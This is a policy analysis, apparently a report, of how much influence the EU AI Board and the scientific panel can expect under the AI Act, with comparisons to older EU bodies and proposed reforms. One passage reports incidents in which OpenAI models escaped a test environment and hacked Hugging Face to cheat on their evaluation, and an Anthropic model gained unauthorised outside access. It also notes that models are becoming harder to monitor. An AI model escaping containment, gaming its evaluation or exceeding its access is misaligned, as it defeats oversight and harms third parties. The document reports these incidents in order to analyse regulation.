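- **Staff.** The AI Office provides the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.
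- **Rules of procedure.** The panel adopts them by a majority of its members, but only on a proposal from the secretariat and with its agreement.
- **Tasks.** The Commission chooses which experts work on which task, in consultation with the chair.

The secretariat's say over the rules of procedure matters most for alerts, because those rules can add requirements for issuing one and set how members vote. Through the secretariat, the AI Office therefore helps decide how easily the panel can send it a warning. BEREC is more separate from the Commission in a comparable situation, because Commission experts may not join the working groups that respond to the Commission's objections.

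This arrangement is partly practical, because sixty part-time experts need staff who can handle confidential documents and the AI Office already has secure systems for this. But the Joint Research Centre could have run the secretariat alone, which would at least have kept the office that receives the alerts out of the panel's administration.

The Commission cannot easily punish an expert for an unwelcome alert. It may end the membership of experts who resign or who break the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation does not list poor advice as a ground for removal. An expert who wants a second term still depends on the Commission's goodwill.

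Lack of pay may discourage experts from raising alerts more than the fear of losing their place on the panel. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so experts who spend weeks testing a model and drafting an alert on their own initiative do that work unpaid.

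## What influence the AI Board and scientific panel can expect

In its first six months, the scientific panel contributed questions to the Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not appear to have sent a qualified alert. The AI Board has given two formal assessments of codes of practice, and the Commission agreed with both. Judging by this short record and by the older advisory bodies, both bodies can probably expect real influence over technical work and much less over decisions to punish a company.

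### Practice up to December 2026

The Board first met in September 2024. On 1 August 2025 it and the Commission both found the code of practice for general-purpose models adequate, according to the European Commission's page on the Board. The providers' obligations began to apply the next day, so a refusal by the Board would have left companies without an accepted code. In July 2026 the two also approved a code on labelling AI-generated content. The divergence rate is therefore zero, but this is weak evidence about the Board's influence, because the Board already had a say in what the codes should cover while the AI Office was overseeing the drafting. The other documents the Board has endorsed deal with medical devices and technical standards.

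The Commission had planned an earlier start for the panel. The rules on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fully enforce them until August 2026. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime. Applications for the panel closed in September 2025, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026), but the Commission did not appoint the 60 members until 1 June 2026. The panel therefore existed for only two of the twelve months it was meant to cover.

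The first enforcement case arose from incidents that summer. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

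The panel joined this inquiry after it began. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the Commission's demand on 9 October. On the same day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, opened a special meeting of the panel about the incidents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has contributed questions since then. The companies had to list every case in which a model escaped, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they changed. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) cites a report that the Commission also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

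Monitoring was on the agenda of the panel's October meeting, so that question may have come from the panel. The AI Office could also have thought of it alone, since OpenAI had itself reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The Commission has not published which questions the panel proposed or how many of them the Office dropped, so outsiders cannot calculate a divergence rate.

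*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

The Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November mentions no qualified alert or formal opinion, and neither does its page on the panel, last updated on 5 November. There is also no public sign that the AI Office has declined one. However, the Office could have received and closed an alert without outsiders learning of it. The panel publishes its opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but artificialintelligenceact.eu does not list alerts among the documents the panel makes public.

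The Board discussed AI incidents at its tenth meeting on 18 November, but the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) records no opinion on them. Much of the agenda concerned industrial uptake, help for small companies and the testing of autonomous vehicles. The Board also endorsed new rules of procedure, under which members will elect a chair for two years. Ireland chaired this meeting because it held the Council's presidency, which changes every six months. A chair with a two-year term is more likely to serve throughout an investigation.

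### Reasons to expect substantial influence

The AI Office is short of experts. Stan put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people in July, and a New York Times article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* reported about 40 people in the AI safety unit in September. The panel's 60 members would add the equivalent of only about six full-time staff if each gave two days a month. But they have expertise in fields that such a small unit can hardly cover in depth, from biological weapons to the measurement of computing power. BEREC is useful to the Commission for a similar reason.

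The AI Office can look for expertise elsewhere, however. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it sought outside experts for a workshop on evaluating the most capable models, and it may appoint evaluators from outside the panel. The US drug regulator, the FDA, came to consult its committees on far fewer new drugs. The AI Office could similarly come to rely on contractors and leave the panel with little to do.

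A public warning from the panel would be hard to ignore, partly because its members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. If the Office did nothing about the model in question, critics such as the German MEP Axel Voss, who already complains that the Commission enforces the Act too weakly, would have a concrete case to cite. However, the rules do not guarantee that the public would hear of a warning. Publicity does not always work either, as the FDA showed when it approved aducanumab against its advisory committee's advice.

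Advice has also had more potential effect since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Before then, an alert could have led to little more than a letter. But the Commission may choose not to use these powers, and the first case may depend on law rather than science. The Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers argue that models which escape during tests fall outside it. Stanciuc reports an opposing view that the companies may have failed to assess risks during internal research. The panel can advise on whether a competent developer would have foreseen the escapes, but the scope of the exemption is a legal question.

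Finally, the governments represented on the Board can block the Commission's draft rules in the Article 98 committee, which gives the Commission a reason to listen to them in the Board too. This gives them little influence over individual cases, because the committee does not vote on those, and a government would need many allies to threaten to block a draft. Governments may also want different things. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading labs, while worries about competitiveness have slowed the Act's implementation.

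### Reasons to expect slight influence

The Commission never has to tell the Board or the panel why it rejected their advice about a model. It can therefore reject advice easily, and the advisers cannot learn which of their arguments failed to persuade it. This matters less if the Commission usually agrees with them. The FDA and the Court of Justice follow most of the advice they receive, though they have no duty to, and the Commission chose to publish its opinion on the 2025 code alongside the Board's assessment.

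Nobody can overrule the Commission either. In the older sectors, a power to overrule an authority seemed to matter most when the authority had firm views, as the German telecoms regulator did on call charges. The AI Office probably has no firm view yet on many technical questions, such as how to measure whether a model would help an inexperienced attacker, so it may adopt a good answer from the panel. But the Commission will have its own views on whether to fine a large American company, and the lack of a power to overrule it matters a great deal in that decision.

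The AI Office also controls much of the agenda. In November it told the Advisory Forum which topics it wanted advice on and invited members to discuss either AI companions or AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. A week later it told the scientific panel which of its priorities needed scientific input. But it also invited panel members to suggest topics, and they can prepare an alert without permission. Control of the agenda can increase the use of advice, because an authority is more likely to act on advice it requested. However, advisers may not get to raise questions the authority would rather avoid.

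Panel members are part-time and most work in academia, so few can spend weeks on an unpaid alert. But their other work also makes them useful, because researchers who study models every day may notice a problem before officials do. Short contributions, such as the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, fit part-time work well.

The panel's hardest problem is its weak access to information about models. Martino Lena notes that the code of practice leaves developers much freedom to decide what is relevant and how much to justify. For example, when OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes, on the cautious assumption that the model was capable but unwilling. That choice is defensible, but outsiders know of it only because OpenAI disclosed it. However, the panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk to issue an alert, and public evidence can provide one. OpenAI and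 Anthropic both disclosed their own incidents, but the panel would find it harder to suspect a less open company.

The arguments for influence apply best to technical questions on which the Office has no settled view. Most of the arguments against it concern decisions in which the Commission has strong interests.

### What the AI bodies share with BEREC, the EDPB and ESMA

| Feature | Older sectors | AI Board | Scientific panel |
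|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to take utmost account | BEREC's advice, and EDPB opinions on national drafts | Only for codes of practice | None |
| Reasons for rejecting advice | National authorities must often give them | None required | Only when the AI Office refuses a request for information |
| Fallback power | Commission veto over some telecoms drafts, EDPB binding rulings, temporary ESMA limits | None | None |
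| Right to draft rules for the Commission | ESMA's technical standards | None | None |
| Publication | All three bodies publish opinions | No duty to publish | Opinions and recommendations, apparently not alerts |
| Members | National regulators | Member state representatives | Independent experts |

The fallback powers in the table apply to national authorities, not to the Commission, so cases in which a body advised the Commission are better precedents. The Commission overrode BEREC on Austria in 2013, and the two clear changes that followed EDPB opinions on data transfers probably had other causes. ESMA has a stronger position because the Commission must explain its objections before it can change a draft standard, but neither AI body has a comparable right.

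The Board resembles BEREC in its membership and in its limited role on codes, but its members do not enforce the rules on models, so they cannot draw on their own cases. The panel is closer to an FDA committee, since both consist of outside experts who advise an agency that mostly chooses when to ask. But FDA committees usually vote in public, so anyone can see when the agency departs from their advice. The panel can send an alert on its own initiative, but it may have to do so in private.

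The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution of August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The panel summarises research on AI in an annual report that is meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and presents it to a dialogue among governments. No authority has to receive its advice and act on it, so the panel cannot ask a regulator to look into a particular model, and no single enforcement office can dismiss its advice. It can expect to affect what governments believe about AI over several years, while the EU panel could in principle provoke an inquiry within weeks.

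### Expectations by type of decision

The expectations below are inferences from the Act, the record in other sectors and six months of practice. No completed enforcement case has tested them.

The panel will probably have most influence on technical methods, such as how to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Contributing to such methods is one of its legal tasks, and in November it began to scope work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, dangerous weapons and loss of control. The Office also has a practical reason to accept good advice, because a company that challenges an evaluation in court will attack its method, and a method with the panel's support is easier to defend. The Board will have less influence, except that the governments represented on it vote in committee on the rules for evaluations. This expectation would be wrong if the Office ignored the panel's main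 recommendations when adopting methods.

The panel can expect moderate influence over model classification, mostly for models below the computation threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, two fifths of the threshold, and the panel finds that it is as good at hacking as much larger models are. Before designating it, the Commission would have to weigh criteria such as the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users, and expert judgement could decide the outcome. Designating a model also doesn't accuse the company of wrongdoing, so it is politically easier for the Commission to follow the panel on designation than on a fine. Above the threshold, the panel has less to add unless a company argues that its model is an exception.

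The panel will probably have modest influence on whether the Commission opens an investigation and more on what it asks. The 2026 inquiry fits this pattern, because the companies' disclosures came months before the panel's questions. An alert from the panel would matter most for a danger that has not yet reached the news. The Board's main right is to be consulted before the Office evaluates a model. Its next meeting is due in early March 2027, so if proceedings open in December or January and the Office wants an early evaluation, the Office will have to consult the Board between meetings. A rushed written consultation could meet the legal requirement without serving its purpose.

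Both bodies can expect only slight direct influence over fines and withdrawal from the market. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU presents these penalties as proof that the Act is strong enough. The Commission's credibility is therefore at stake whether or not it uses them. It must also consider the law, the economy and relations with the United States, and the panel has no special authority on any of these.

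Scientific advice may still limit what the Commission can do, though the panel is probably better able to discourage a severe penalty than to bring one about. If the panel found a model dangerous, the Commission could accept the finding and still choose a milder measure. But if it found the evidence of danger weak, a company would cite that finding in court to challenge any fine based on that evidence.

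### What reforms would cost

The Commission could publish a reply to each formal opinion, saying what it accepted and why it rejected the rest. National data protection authorities already answer the EDPB within two weeks. Replying should take little staff time. If the Board and the panel issued ten opinions a year, and each reply took one official two weeks, the total would be 20 weeks, less than half of one post. The replies would have to leave out confidential details, and some would be boilerplate. The Commission might also respond by asking for fewer formal opinions and taking more advice informally, as it did with the panel's questions, so that published replies covered a shrinking share of the advice.

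Reasons for closing an alert would be more valuable, because a mistaken closure could leave a dangerous model without scrutiny and nobody could easily challenge it. The Office could send the reasons in confidence to the panel and the Board, and publish a short version once any investigation had ended. With few alerts likely, this would take little work. Written reasons could help a later claimant, which the Commission may see as a drawback. Without a new law, the Commission could amend the panel's implementing regulation with the committee's approval, or the Office could start giving reasons voluntarily. The Office could also publish a yearly count of alerts received, followed and closed, which would at least show whether the procedure is in use.

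A firmer deadline is harder to design. Limiting the Office to one request for more information would stop it from postponing its two-week deadline endlessly. But a strict two-week limit could encourage the Office to close alerts, since that is the quickest way to meet it. The telecoms procedure, with its short first check and longer full review, is a better model. Under a similar rule, the Office could keep an alert open by stating within two weeks what it still needed to find out.

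None of these reforms would give the panel better evidence. Paying experts for alerts they start themselves would help, and the Commission could limit the cost by paying only when a majority of the panel adopts the alert. Martino Lena proposes a public list of the points at which developers make judgements about safety, so that companies would have to disclose each choice in a comparable form. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups go further and ask the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. That would take more staff than the Office has now, and companies would worry about their trade secrets.

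The most ambitious reform would be a fallback power, such as a right for two thirds of the Board to require an evaluation of a model. It would stop the Commission from ignoring a widely shared concern, but governments could also use it to burden foreign rivals of their own companies, and the Office would have to assign scarce staff to cases it had not chosen. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to create this power, and in July 2026 they instead reduced the Board from joint assessor of the codes to adviser.
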